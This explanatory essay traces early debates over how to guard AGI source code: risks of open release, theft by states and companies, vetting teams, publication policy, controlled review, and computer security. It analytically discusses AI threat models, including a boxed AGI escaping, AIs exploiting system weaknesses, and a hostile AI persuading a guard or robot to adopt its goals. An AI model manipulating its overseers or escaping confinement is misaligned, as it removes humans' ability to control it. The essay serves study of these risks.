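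Goertzel also asked what "provably" could mean, since a mathematical proof applies to the real world only under certain assumptions, and somebody has to judge whether they are reasonable. A LessWrong commenter agreed that a complete proof was out of reach, because nobody had proved anything about a program nearly that complex and the proof would be as likely to contain mistakes as the program. But the commenter saw many options between waiting for a proof and building an AGI in the hope that it works out. AI researchers seemed to publish everything and take no precautions, which the commenter thought was definitely wrong.

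Goertzel accepted that AGI carried significant risks. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) begins with points on which he and Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, agreed, including that humanity was on a risky course. So they disagreed about how likely a disaster was, and the calculation can include that disagreement.

Suppose each of n holders independently has a 5% chance of running the code, and let q be the chance that running it is disastrous. If every copy has the same flaw, the chance of disaster is q × (1 − 0.95ⁿ). If running the code is certain to cause disaster, going from one holder to fifty raises this chance from 5% to 92%. If q is one in ten, it rises from 0.5% to about 9%. The risk is roughly eighteen times higher with fifty holders in both cases, so even somebody who thinks the institute greatly exaggerated the danger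 has a reason to be careful with copies.

Goertzel has a better reply if he can show that launching would do more good than harm on average. Extra holders of the code would then make a good outcome more likely, and the problem would be a single team that waited for an unattainable proof. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg also recognise the opposite error, in which the most pessimistic member of a group may stop a worthwhile project because any one member can block it. Goertzel also thought that open development would make AGI safer, which would lower q.

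The two sides still disagree about whether good intentions and patient teaching are enough. Shapira titled one chapter of the recorded debate *Dr. Ben Goertzel vs. Liron Shapira* "Alignment Is Just Good Parenting" (alignment now means making an AI's goals match what people want). Another chapter is about keeping goals stable while an AI modifies itself. A kind and patient programmer may be a good person to have the code if the goals the AI learned from its teachers survive that process, but if they don't, he may not find out until the AI has already changed.

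## Who was expected to take the code on purpose?

Companies had a large part in the 1999 plan. Yudkowsky wanted them to write and sell modules for Aicore and pay for better ones, but he worried that one company would end up controlling the whole project. This was the debate's first fear about people who would take the code deliberately, and at that stage it had little to do with catastrophe.

### Capture by a vendor

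Yudkowsky's word for the problem was "decommoditize". A software company takes an open programming language and adds features that work only with its own products. Programmers start to use those features, their programs stop running on the free version, and the company eventually controls a language it didn't design. Flare was an easy target because it stored programs as XML, a format made of labelled tags, and anyone can invent new tags. Yudkowsky accepted that anybody could take over a program that was easy to extend, but said that "an open architecture lets you grab it back". He wanted to build the Flare interpreter (the program that runs Flare code) out of interchangeable parts, so that volunteers could support a company's private tags by adding a library.

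With Aicore he was more worried about fragmentation. Companies would compete to supply add-on modules, which he welcomed, but rival collections of modules might split the architecture into incompatible versions. Users content with Aicore One might also refuse to move to Aicore Two and Aicore Three, the releases that led towards a seed AI. To keep them upgrading, the institute would have to offer the better software "not once but every single time".

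Patents worried Yudkowsky more than rival versions did. When a company makes its own version of an open program, everyone else still has the original, but a patent owner can stop other people from using an idea at all, even if they thought of it themselves. Yudkowsky imagined a company that writes the first vision module for Aicore. If it patented the mere idea of such a module, he would feel free to evade the patent by any means necessary, because the idea was obvious to any professional. But he admitted that if the company had spent money on research and found an algorithm that every vision module needs, it would ordinarily have a legitimate claim. An American patent filed in 2002 would have run until 2022, and he wanted the AI finished by 2010. Even a five-year patent would have been too long for his schedule.

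Yudkowsky proposed to deal with this through the licence. Under "copyleft", programmers keep the copyright in code they give away and use it to require that others pass the code on freely too. He wanted a "patentleft" that did the same for inventions. Merely by developing a patented module with Aicore, a company would give every open-source project the right to use the patented idea. He thought this fair because he had given his own ideas away. If the licence failed in court, anonymous volunteers abroad would write the disputed modules, and the installer would fetch them from Chinese or Russian servers. Users might still be liable, so he expected to lose some nervous corporations and carry on with people who didn't have enough money to be worth suing.

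Yudkowsky made one exception that looks odd in hindsight. He thought a company could keep an algorithm secret by shipping only compiled or scrambled code, as long as others were allowed to reinvent it. So he objected to patents, which require the inventor to publish the method, but accepted that a company might keep secret how to build part of a mind. This makes sense if he was worried about delay. Someone worried about what a company might do with a mind would probably have preferred patents to secrecy.

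Given his race with nanotechnology, a blocking patent could still contribute to a catastrophe, but only by delaying the good project. He doesn't suggest in these passages that the company's own version might kill people.

### Profit as a danger in itself

In the plan, Yudkowsky hoped that supporters would get rich by selling technical support, training and side applications, some of which could be closed-source products of private companies. But he warned that if they let this divert their efforts or their purpose, they would "probably fail and be left with nothing". He saw profit as a distraction for the builders and patents as an obstacle.

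Commercial misuse is itself the danger only if a company launches something harmful. A company might do so because it is in a hurry, or because it has given the AI goals that suit only the owner. Both ideas appear in writing from the following decade, though not as a theory of companies. Yudkowsky complained about impatient investors in 2008, and the LessWrong critic of open-source AGI worried about altered goals in 2010.

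The argument about hurry resembles the usual one for regulating dangerous industries. Suppose a company gains G if it launches first and all goes well, loses L if the launch goes wrong, and estimates the chance of that as q. Launching pays when (1 − q)G > qL, or q < G/(G + L). The company can't lose more than it is worth. If it is worth $10 billion and stands to gain $30 billion, it should accept any risk below 75%, because its calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else.

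This works well for a chemical plant but less well for a superintelligence that kills everybody, because the shareholders die too, and no sane director would take a 75% chance of that for $30 billion. Nobody at a company has to be wicked for it to launch too early, but the company must believe either that the risk is small or that a competitor will launch anyway. In the first case, it has made the same mistake as the well-meaning researcher, though it also makes money from it.

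A different weakness of the argument about the owner's goals is that it assumes the owner can get the AI to pursue them. Yudkowsky thought this was most of the difficulty. A company that tells a self-improving AI to maximise profits, without understanding how the AI's goals will change as it rewrites itself, would probably cause the same accident as a careless researcher rather than gain a commercial empire. Selfish goals become a separate danger only once somebody has solved enough of the problem to make an AI reliably obedient. A stolen or purchased copy of that solution would then be more valuable to a tyrant than the rest of the program.

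### Would anybody bother to steal it?

In November 2009, LessWrong invited readers to submit questions for Yudkowsky to answer on video. In *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a member called MichaelGR asked about code theft, which he had blogged about in 2007. He expected governments and other powerful organisations to notice AGI research after a few more breakthroughs. They might spy on a project, steal the code when it was almost ready, and launch their copy first "without all the care and understanding required". He asked what the institute was doing about this or, if it thought the scenario unrealistic, why.

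Several people thought theft was unrealistic. Johnicholas called the fear that others will steal your ideas a "crank trope" and thought it far more likely that the institute was slower than the rest of the world at developing any kind of AI. He later explained that he didn't object to asking the question, but he thought people interested in AGI were a small, self-selected fringe with a high opinion of their own importance, and so were likely to overestimate how interesting they looked to outsiders. He also argued that a group that guards its ideas too closely cuts itself off and innovates more slowly.

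RobQ, who worked in computer security, replied that Johnicholas had no idea how many intrusions American companies suffered every day from foreign governments and ordinary criminals. Another member, timtyler, mentioned how far Apple went to hide its prototypes. Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, answered that people seldom steal abstract ideas, and that more often an inventor can't get anyone to take them up. He said Apple and Microsoft did take ideas from Xerox, but Xerox had done little with them for years.

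RobQ and Vassar could both be right, because they were talking about different things. A theory of intelligence is hard to recognise as valuable and hard to use without its author. A finished program is a file, and an intruder who copies everything he finds may take it without knowing what it is. An AGI project would presumably start as a theory that people ignore and develop into a program, which is the kind of thing people steal every day. MichaelGR was asking about the late stage, when the code is nearly ready, but most of the objections describe the early stage.

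MichaelGR thought that anyone building something that could overthrow every power structure in the world should expect spies, or worse, and he pointed to nuclear espionage. Alyssa Vance, who also worked with the institute, replied that the idea of a nuclear chain reaction was not secret by default. One physicist, Leo Szilard, saw what it could do and had his patent classified. Without him, she thought, the idea would probably have appeared in the physics journals. Her example shows that governments can fail to notice an idea. But once the United States had a bomb project, the Soviet Union placed sources inside it and obtained details of the design, despite some of the strictest secrecy of the war.

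Vance argued more generally that powerful organisations often overlook what matters. To steal an AGI, an organisation would have to believe that AGI was possible and that this particular group could build it, in a field where so many had failed. As an example, she said that in 2001 Warren Buffett and Ted Turner had noticed hundreds of poorly guarded nuclear weapons in Russia and had to start the Nuclear Threat Initiative because no one else was doing anything. That is not quite right, since the American government had been paying to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons for about ten years by then. She also cited Neville Chamberlain, who did not see that Hitler wanted to control Europe, and Stalin, who ignored warnings of a German invasion.

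Jess Riedel objected that such cases don't show that organisations normally overlook important things, and said he could think of a dozen in which a powerful organisation had realised something important. Neither he nor Vance had a way to count how often each happened. But the risk of theft depends less on the average organisation than on the most attentive one. Suppose that 20 agencies and companies are able to break in, and each has only a 10% chance of seeing what the project is worth. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Shared opinions would lower that figure, but even if Vance was right about nearly all of them, one of the others could still steal MichaelGR's code.

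Dan Armak concluded from Vance's argument that if only credible projects attract thieves, the institute had an interest in looking incompetent. Vance may not have intended this implication, and looking incompetent would conflict with the charity's need for donors and recruits.

### Protection before there is anything to protect

MichaelGR's best argument was about timing. He thought the institute's supporters could not believe that AGI was the most important thing in the world and also expect nobody to bother with it. If researchers published their breakthroughs, the wrong people would eventually notice, and nobody could say when. He recalled that Yudkowsky had once put AGI 5 to 100 years away. With a range that wide, a project can't wait until the last two years to start on security. He also suspected that an AGI team would get few chances to recover from a security mistake.

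Vladimir Nesov thought it too early to work on the problem, partly because the institute would quite possibly never help program a friendly AI directly. He thought others might take the work up seriously once awareness spread. MichaelGR was not entirely convinced, but he sensibly widened the question to cover everyone working on AGI. The wider question also answered timtyler's doubt that the institute would get anywhere before its competitors, because whoever came first could have the same problem.

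Vassar disputed the premise that a project attracts more attention as it nears success. In his reading of the history of science, powerful people don't notice a breakthrough merely because it is close. He thought uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, might be an exception, because it would probably take a huge engineering project that outsiders could see after the scientists had finished, whereas with AGI, he wrote, "the science IS the project".

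If Vassar was right, neither thieves nor the people guarding the code would get much warning that it was worth stealing. Within a few weeks, an uninteresting research program might produce the most valuable file in the world, with only the security bought for the original research. An intruder who had broken in earlier for some trivial reason could still have access. Under a hard takeoff this period could be very short, which would also leave less time for theft, so it isn't obvious that Vassar's view makes things worse overall. It does mean that waiting for spies to show an interest is a bad way to decide when to start securing the code.

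How much effort to put into security in the meantime depends on how far off AGI is. Elsewhere in the thread, Vassar put the chance that somebody would develop a non-friendly AGI at slightly under 10% by 2030 and slightly over 85% by 2080, provided civilisation continued more or less as it was. If those estimates were right, Nesov had a point in 2009, since heavy security would probably have been wasted for at least twenty years, while its drawbacks, including the isolation that Johnicholas warned about, would have begun at once. Habits that take little effort but are hard to add later would have been easier to justify.

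### Which thieves could have used it?

Nick Tarleton raised the difficulty that I think the others should have spent more time on.

He asked why an organisation that understood AGI well enough to steal it, but not well enough to be careful with it, would have no project of its own. He argued that such an organisation would more likely be running a project already, with far more money and far less caution than the institute, in which case the theft would hardly matter. MichaelGR replied that it might or might not have one, and that he didn't want to argue about the details of an imagined plot. He was worried about anyone, including well-intentioned people, who saw AGI as a source of power and wanted it "on their side".

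He did suggest one thief who fits Tarleton's description fairly well. A group of AGI researchers might understand a published breakthrough and realise that they were too far behind to catch up. Their best chance of being first would be to persuade an intelligence agency to steal the code for them. The researchers would supply the understanding and the agency would carry out the theft, so neither would need the combination of qualities that Tarleton found so unlikely.

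In a 2015 book chapter, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy warned that an inventor who announces a working AI may put himself in danger, because powerful entities will try to steal it. He listed the likely adversaries as security agencies, government representatives, the military, multinational corporations, competing scientists, foreign governments and potentially anyone else who understands the invention's value. Vance, however, thought most organisations would fail to understand that value.

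Yampolskiy expected these adversaries to target the inventor as well as the invention. They might restrict his freedom or threaten his safety to stop him from leaking information, or to make him help them understand what he had built. His help would get a thief past the obstacle that newcomers met at Novamente. Coercion is easier for governments, which can detain people, than for criminals and rival laboratories, for whom a kidnapping is much riskier than a break-in. An inventor who keeps quiet avoids some of this danger, but gives up outside help and criticism when he may need them most.

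A thief who understood the code would still need a computer to run it on, and estimates of what that would cost varied widely. In *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a commenter called mormon2 claimed that the institute couldn't afford the hardware for a human-level AI. CannibalSmith followed with a rough calculation based on a video about simulating neurons. If a supercomputer costing $1.3 million can simulate 10⁴ neurons and a brain has 10¹¹, one brain needs 10⁷ supercomputers, which would cost $13 trillion, nearly a year's output of the American economy. If the price of computing halved every two years, it would take about 47 years for the cost to fall to $1 million.

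Yudkowsky's 1999 plan had budgeted a couple of million dollars for the final run. This doesn't contradict the $13 trillion figure, because he didn't intend to simulate neurons, but the two figures lead to opposite conclusions about theft. If running the code takes $13 trillion, nobody can use it, so there is little need to guard it. But a medium-sized company could afford two million, and so could a rich individual who found a supercomputer owner willing to rent out a machine without asking questions. Yudkowsky himself had hoped to find vendors who would "turn a blind eye" when the time came.

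Learning and running may also need different machines. Yudkowsky guessed that Chrystalyn would be slow and use a lot of memory, but that it might learn its heuristics on a SPARC, a processor used in expensive workstations, and then run on an ordinary PC. If so, a thief who copied the program after it had learned would not have needed the workstation. This would have made the later copy much more dangerous than one taken before the learning, even if the hand-written code was the same in both.

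Two years earlier, in a comment discussed in *Still More on Superlativity* (2007), Tarleton had argued that AGI and molecular nanotechnology could let small groups achieve enormous goals largely independently of social, cultural and political forces. Dale Carrico, who wrote the blog, probably disagreed "decisively", depending on what Tarleton meant by "largely". He did not believe that a marginal subculture could bring about a radical technological future on its own. Carrico was talking about enthusiasts who hoped to build these technologies, but his objection applies to thieves too. A gang with a stolen seed AI still needs electricity, hardware, money and people who don't report it, unless the AI improves so fast that it soon needs none of them.

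The most likely users depend on how finished the code is. While it is half-built, competing scientists are probably the only people who could get much out of it, and they would learn from it rather than run it. Once it works but needs rare expertise and a large machine, a government or a big company has the best chance of using it, alone or with the help of such scientists. Ordinary criminals could steal it at any stage, but they would probably have to sell it to someone who could use it. Only a finished seed AI that runs on cheap hardware would be as usable by a lone malicious person as by a state. People in this circle feared that case most, and it requires the most assumptions.

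The institute's own leaders might also misuse the code, in which case no theft would be needed. An anonymous participant in the 2009 thread asked what evidence outsiders had that these leaders were not sociopaths planning to take over the universe for themselves. Published essays about ethics proved little, since a clever deceiver would write them too. Yudkowsky answered that people would have to make do with the base rate of sociopathy among highly intelligent people, that deceivers would probably fake something other than the group's own nerdiness, and that a group of sociopaths could have got away with nasty things that would have left visible traces. He then asked why anyone would put the question to him, which was a fair point but did not resolve the questioner's doubt. Timtyler suggested more openness about the organisation, but doubted that the institute would agree, because its reasons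 for not publishing everything would apply here as well.

By the time large laboratories were working on AGI, writers on security mostly assumed that states would be interested. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* predicts that advanced attackers will target the developers, companies that sell them critical supplies, and organisations that hold strategically useful information.

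## What safeguards were proposed for the code and its keepers?

In about 2002, Yudkowsky posted "So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer" on the SL4 wiki, describing what he wanted from the people who would write the institute's AI. This was about seven years before MichaelGR asked what the institute was doing about theft. Years later, readers mostly remembered the document for how good it said a recruit had to be.

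### A small, vetted team

One reader recalled several pages explaining that even the world's best programmers might not be good enough, and then a remark that the team would probably use Java, an ordinary commercial language. Everyone else could give money or try for one of the few places for programmers who weren't geniuses.

The document also covered the handling of code. In 2011 a LessWrong commenter with no ties to the institute called it "woefully obsolete" but wrote that it had stricter procedures for AI code than the institute used for its money. The commenter suspected that any later changes had made the procedures stricter still, but didn't describe any of them. So Yudkowsky had evidently thought about access to the code, but the comment doesn't show whether his rules would have worked.

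He chose Java more to guard against accidents than theft. He wanted a thoroughly tested language that ran in a tight "sandbox", which limits what a program can reach on its machine, and above all he wanted to avoid C++. A C++ program can write past the end of its allotted memory and overwrite whatever is next to it. Someone in a later discussion of the document didn't want an AI to lose its highest goal that way.

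Keeping the team small means fewer people can lose a laptop, take a bribe or start the program too early. A small team had also begun to look practical once Yudkowsky decided that a private research team might not need a thousand volunteers. Corwin (2005), in *Fwd*, forwarded a message by Michael Wilson to SL4. Wilson accepted the idea of a single theorist and doubted that a large team of programmers would add much. He was talking about productivity, but his view suited people who worried about leaks.

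Vetting is the difficult part. In *Above-Average AI Scientists*, Yudkowsky describes an eager volunteer with a master's degree in chemistry who could not be convinced that he had no hope of doing Friendly AI work. Yudkowsky adds that people find it hard to distinguish levels of ability above their own. By that reasoning, a recruiter can turn away candidates who are clearly too weak but can't reliably rank those who are stronger than he is.

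Honesty is harder to test than ability. Yudkowsky told applicants that mentioning the International Math Olympiad would help get his attention, but no comparable credential exists for trustworthiness. Goertzel's reading period and trial task were a fair test of skill, but a spy would behave well until they ended. *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, a later plan for the institute, calls for people who are "trustworthy, altruistic, hard-working" and highly capable. The plan does not assume that the institute should host such a team.

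A high standard can also put off good candidates, and its author may not notice because those people don't write in. A recruiter for the institute reported that more than one brilliant, capable person had not made contact because they weren't sure they were good enough. Yudkowsky agreed that the document needed updating. The people who did apply would have been disproportionately sure of themselves. This is worrying because they may one day have to decide whether an AI is safe to start, and the unilateralist's curse makes the most confident holder of the code the most dangerous.

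### Keeping the AI work apart

In 2009 the institute lost $118,803 to theft. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's review of its tax filings, alerted LessWrong readers to the loss. Supporters said the money was taken by a contractor whose job required access to it. Vassar had told donors that the institute trusted this person and that the person abused that trust. The case was still in the criminal courts in 2011, and the institute had not recovered most of the money.

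One reader argued that stealing a program isn't much harder than stealing from a bank account, so anyone thinking of donating should first check that the donation would not make the danger worse. The reader said any organisation studying AGI should have protection against intruders and industrial spies at least as strict as biosafety level 4, the strictest grade of biological laboratory, used for agents such as the Ebola virus.

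The comparison is good in one respect, because a virus and a program can both multiply from a single escaped sample. But a level 4 laboratory mainly guards against accidents. Its suits and airlocks would not have stopped the contractor, who had permission to be inside. The institute also had far too little money to meet the demand. An early draft of the same review found that the institute's assets would not cover a year of its current spending.

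Several people replied that there was nothing to guard yet, because the institute was not working directly on building an AGI and would not be in the near future. One of them agreed that security would become a serious matter if the institute started to make dramatic progress. Another commenter worried instead that Google employees would build an AGI first in their spare time, which security at the institute could not have prevented. This commenter estimated that a thousand of them, each working on it for an hour a month, might finish in 2017 what would take Yudkowsky until 2031. Someone else objected that novel problems can't be divided up so neatly.

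A more useful reply was that the institute's activities were separate. Yudkowsky and his colleague Marcello Herreshoff did the AI work, which had little to do with the annual conference or the visitors' programme, so careless bookkeeping in one area was weak evidence of how the institute handled research in another. People complained far more often that Yudkowsky was too secretive about his work than that he was careless with it. Another commenter was at least 95% confident that the institute had different rules for money and code. But one reader pointed out that a failure of internal controls is evidence that there will be others.

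Who was right depends on how well the research was separated from the institute's other work. A dishonest bookkeeper who can't log in to the research computers is no threat to the research. But if one person administers all the machines, or everybody works in the same house on the same network, there is little real separation. In a related exchange, somebody asked whether the latest research was stored unencrypted on Yudkowsky's laptop, and whether a visiting fellow could walk into the institute's house, plug in a USB stick and leave with the draft of a seed AI.

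*Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010) invited people to apply by email, described the process as informal, and told them to err on the side of applying. But the institute tried to keep visitors on safe subjects. *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (December 2009) lists their work as including decision theory, reasoning about one's own place in the world, and "other non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI".

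It isn't clear that decision theory belongs on a list of safe subjects. Yudkowsky had said in the Eurisko thread that precise self-modification depends on a better decision theory, so a visitor who made real progress on one would have helped with one of the hardest parts of a seed AI. The person who asked about the USB stick saw a similar difficulty. The institute wanted many outside researchers to work on ethics and moral psychology, but their results would have to be turned into mathematics in the AI's goal system, and it was unclear how much outsiders could contribute without seeing that mathematics.

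The Manhattan Project had faced the same choice. It told most of its workers only what they needed for their own tasks, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs, one of the Soviet sources inside it, had a job that required him to know a great deal about the bomb's design. Separation protects well against visitors, accountants and conference staff, but it does little about the few people who need to see everything for their work, and a serious thief would approach them.

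### Deciding what to publish

Keeping all the research secret would have defeated one of the institute's purposes, which was to teach other builders how to make AI safe. Around the start of 2013, somebody asked Muehlhauser why the institute kept any secrets if it wanted others to use its safety methods. He answered that it had to decide case by case. He was about to meet Yudkowsky and a few others to discuss whether to publish a particular result. The institute planned to openly discuss the many questions that carried little risk.

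Publication is as hard to undo as a leak, so a group in doubt should wait if waiting does no harm. But waiting does harm when the result would have helped someone else avoid a disaster. Muehlhauser gave a reason to take that harm seriously, which was that he did not expect the institute's own AGI design to be ahead of the others. If another project is going to finish first, a safety method that the institute keeps to itself won't help anyone.

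He therefore wanted to build relationships with leading AGI researchers and make the safety work available to them, while staying alert to information hazards, the risks of spreading true information. But he thought it was probably too early to put much effort into persuasion, because the institute would need clearer arguments and more visible progress to reach even 10% of the most intelligent AI researchers. He estimated that the first AGIs were ten to forty years away and thought the people who would build them were probably not the ones then working on the subject. He warned that Yudkowsky might disagree with some of this.

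The exchange doesn't address a weakness in judging results one at a time. Five papers may each be harmless but together give a competitor the piece he was missing, and a committee that asks only whether the next paper is dangerous can approve all five. The same few people also make every decision, so any blind spot they share will affect the whole series. In 2018 the institute began keeping new results private unless it had decided to release them.

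Neither policy protects against theft. If anything, they make the remaining secrets more attractive, because a thief can assume that the institute withheld what it considered most powerful.

### Reading without copying

The LessWrong commenter who warned in December 2010 that if the code were open, whoever was in the biggest hurry would launch it first also suggested a compromise. Ideally, trustworthy outsiders would study the code in a controlled place and leave without a copy. They could look for mistakes, as readers of open-source software do, but couldn't start the program themselves.

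American courts use something similar in patent cases. An expert for one company reads the other's source code on a computer with no internet connection and can usually print only a limited number of pages. This works partly because a judge can punish an expert who breaks the rules, but the threat of punishment is less of a deterrent if the expert expects to gain a superintelligence by stealing the code.

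A rough calculation shows why the number of reviewers matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the program has a fatal flaw its developers have missed. Each reviewer has a 30% chance of finding it and a 2% chance of leaking enough for somebody else to cause a disaster. If these chances are independent, the total risk with k reviewers is 1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.7ᵏ) × 0.98ᵏ. The risk is 20% with no reviewers, falls to about 12% with three or four, and rises to about 19% with ten. The inputs are invented, but the pattern is fairly general, because the first few reviewers find most of what reviewers can find, while each extra one adds roughly the same risk of a leak.

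A guard who searches reviewers' bags can't stop them from remembering what they read, so the arrangement protects some programs better than others. Nobody could have memorised Novamente's 300-page design and all its code in an afternoon. Yudkowsky, however, came to think that "AI is not a coding problem" and that most of what people would have to put into an AI would not be low-level code. If the difficult part is a theory, a reviewer good enough to check it will leave knowing the most valuable part of the project.

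The commenter's own objection was that recruiting reviewers would reveal that a project has an AGI worth reviewing, making it a target for espionage and attack. The project could show each reviewer an isolated component without saying what it is for. That might be enough to catch programming errors, but a reviewer judging whether the AI's goals will stay good as it rewrites itself probably needs to see how the parts fit together.

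Review is most useful against the team's own ignorance, which measures for keeping people out cannot fix. Even a perfectly guarded laboratory can launch a bad AI if everyone inside makes the same mistake.

### Making computers themselves secure

All these safeguards assume that people can keep a file from leaving a computer. *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (Dai, 2012) quotes and answers a comment by Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar known for his early work on digital money. Szabo called questions about AGI and its goals hopelessly vague, and thought the only real issues were computer security and the protection of property. He thought that if people could protect computers against hostile software as well as a good cipher protects a message, the software's intelligence and goals would not matter.

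His model was symmetric-key encryption, in which the same secret key locks and unlocks a message. Some ciphers of this kind depend on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If such functions exist, cleverness doesn't help the attacker. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and a machine that tried 10³⁰ per second would need more than 10³⁹ years to test them all.

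Szabo was talking about protecting people from an AI, but better computers would also protect the AI's code from people. Encryption alone would not be enough to protect the code. It makes a stolen backup useless to anyone without the key, but a computer ordinarily has to decrypt a program to run it, and developers have to decrypt the source code to work on it, so a thief can wait and steal the decrypted copy.

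Wei Dai had once agreed with Szabo. He wrote Crypto++, a widely used open-source encryption library, shortly after reading a Vernor Vinge novel about a hostile superintelligence, because he hoped better security would help people survive one. He gave two reasons for changing his mind.

One argument was that defenders were losing everywhere except in cryptography. Szabo had linked to a 2004 report on making Windows XP safe from viruses, and eight years later malicious software was still easily infecting much newer systems. Even OpenSSH and OpenSSL, programs designed to provide security, had contained flaws that let attackers in. This also weakens any plan for guarding AI code, since a thief may get in through the project's own security software.

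Dai's other reason was that nobody can define complete security without referring to goals. Imagine a person in an impregnable fortress who receives a philosophical argument from a hostile AI. The argument is wrong but extremely convincing, and he replaces his goals with the AI's. It is unclear whether he has kept his property. The AI might do the same to his robot servant, which would still believe it was serving him. Nobody could call the person or the robot "subverted" without knowing what each was supposed to want, so Dai concluded that fully solving security was not very different from making an AI friendly.

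This is a strong reply to the claim that security is all that matters. It is a weaker objection to the modest aim of keeping a file in a building, because checking whether a copy has left usually doesn't require a theory of anyone's goals. But it does apply to the people who guard the file, since a bad safety argument could persuade a programmer to release the code. That isn't hacking in the usual sense, and encryption would not prevent it.

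In his reply, Szabo now called computer security and law the two most important things to study. Law, he said, had been developed and tested by millions of people over more than a thousand years. He still thought "AGI" and "friendliness" too vague to be useful. Instead of an AI's goals, he suggested studying postconditions, statements that must be true when a piece of software finishes. Other programs could then ignore the output of any program that violated one.

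A lawyer in the same thread objected that law depends on individuals such as police officers to enforce it, and that in the United States Congress can undo almost any judge-made rule by passing a statute. Another commenter doubted that law would restrain something more powerful than the people enforcing it, since financiers already outmanoeuvre their regulators quite often. A better comparison might be civilian control of the army, which seems to have improved in rich countries more through changes in ideology and technology than through law. For protecting code, law looks most promising against companies, which have assets to lose and are easy to find. But it works mostly by punishing people afterwards, and a hard takeoff might leave no chance to do that.

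Peterson, Miller and Duettmann returned to the subject in 2017 in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, with a view closer to Szabo's. They argued that guarding the first AGI would not be enough. Even if its builders confined it in an impenetrable virtual box, knowledge of how to build an AGI would spread quickly, and other people would build their own and let them loose. Those AIs would be good at finding weaknesses in any system they met, so the world would be safe from AGI only if it was already safe from cyberattack.

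They thought most of the necessary techniques had existed since the 1960s and 1970s. Their main example was capability-based security, in which a program can use only what someone has explicitly given it. On most computers, a photo editor can open nearly any file its user can. Under a capability system, it would get access to one photo. An attacker who took over the editor would get only that photo, so a flaw in a trivial program on a researcher's machine would no longer expose the AI's source code.

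Peterson and colleagues saw getting people to adopt secure systems as the main obstacle. Trillions of dollars' worth of software rests on foundations that nobody can make secure, and hardly anyone will throw it away. They hoped to grow secure systems inside the existing ones until people could gradually switch, much as building codes require owners to strengthen old buildings against earthquakes when they renovate. Their best example of secure software was seL4, the small central part of an operating system. It has a mathematical proof of its security and had withstood an attack by professional testers that, according to Peterson and colleagues, no other software had survived. But the proof assumes, among other things, that its model of the hardware is accurate.

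Their account of why small projects neglect security fits the early AGI groups well. Attackers concentrate on big targets, so a new project sensibly spends its money on the other problems that are more likely to sink it. By the time it becomes a target, it has built everything on weak foundations and can afford to manage the problem without fixing it. An AGI project that followed this path might have no time to rebuild, if Vassar was right that success would come with little warning. They also expected a major breach to make things worse at first, because frightened organisations would put more effort into the familiar methods that had just failed.

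The same three writers proposed a different way to limit the damage from any single AGI. They agreed that a hard takeoff was more likely than a slow one. But they argued that if the builders understand the first AGI well enough to give it the right goals, the builders should also be able to stop it from taking over the world. The writers wanted the builders to use that ability to have many parties deploy AGIs at the same time, each serving different ends and none able to dominate.

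This might work if the builders are careful and everybody waits for the agreed moment. It is much less convincing if somebody has stolen an early copy, since the thief has no reason to wait. Peterson and colleagues recognised a similar problem with defences against nanotechnology. A jointly designed system would be safest if everyone switched it on together, but they saw "no simple answer" to the risk that the first side to be ready might strike before the others were.

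### Combining the safeguards

Their paper also describes six ways to get a person or program to do what one asks, which can be applied to the people who keep the code. One can choose whom to ask, inspect how they work, limit what they can do, explain the request well, reward cooperation, and monitor the results. Each method can compensate for weaknesses in the others. Computer security, for instance, limits what an agent can do but doesn't address whether the agent would profit from misbehaving.

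The early proposals for protecting AI code relied heavily on choosing the right people. They included less on limiting what those people could do, and almost nothing on monitoring them. The institute lost its money through the same weakness, because it had picked someone it trusted and had not put sufficient controls on the access that came with the job. A rule that two people must approve any copy of the code, together with a log that neither can alter, would make security depend less on either person's integrity.

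| Safeguard | Well-meaning but careless researcher | Company after profit or control | Thief who means harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, vetted team | Keeps him away from the code, unless he is already on the team | Can refuse to sell or share, but can't stop the company from writing its own AI | Leaves fewer people to bribe or threaten, but a dishonest member can take everything |
| AI work kept apart from other activities | Keeps visitors and office staff from seeing the code | Has little effect | Stops casual theft, but not an attack on the few people who see everything |
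| Case-by-case publication | Can teach him about the danger while holding back the means | May delay a company that needs the result, until somebody else discovers it | Does nothing to protect unpublished work |
| Controlled review | Lets outsiders catch the team's own mistakes | Gives no protection if a reviewer works for a competitor | Limits copying, but reveals that there is something to steal |
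| Secure computers everywhere | Doesn't stop him from launching, but may limit what his AI can break into | Works the same way, though companies have had little incentive to adopt it | Makes the code harder to steal and the AI harder to use as a weapon |

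## Why did critics want the code open?

Most of the early safeguards for AI code relied on choosing good people and trusting them with it. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, thought this was SIAI's basic error. Yudkowsky had argued that the brightest researchers could be left to handle Friendly AI. Hibbard replied on the SL4 and AGI mailing lists that history "vividly teaches the danger of trusting the good intentions of individuals".

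### Who checks the designers?

Hibbard doubted that the researchers' intentions would count for much. He expected breakthroughs to come from individuals, many of whom would want AI to serve everyone, but rich organisations would get their ideas by reading the published papers, hiring the researchers or buying the work. A government could also seize the work and forbid publication, as he said had happened to research on cryptography in the 1970s. That precedent is weaker than he suggested, because although American officials did try to silence some cryptographers, the most important results of the decade were published. He also expected the most powerful AIs to run on computers costing $5 billion, which no individual researcher could afford.

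The owners would then give the AI their own values, which are profit for a company and political and military power for a government. Hibbard found nothing in the institute's guidelines to stop them. The guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "programmers' intentions" without strict definitions, so whoever built the AI could define them as they liked.

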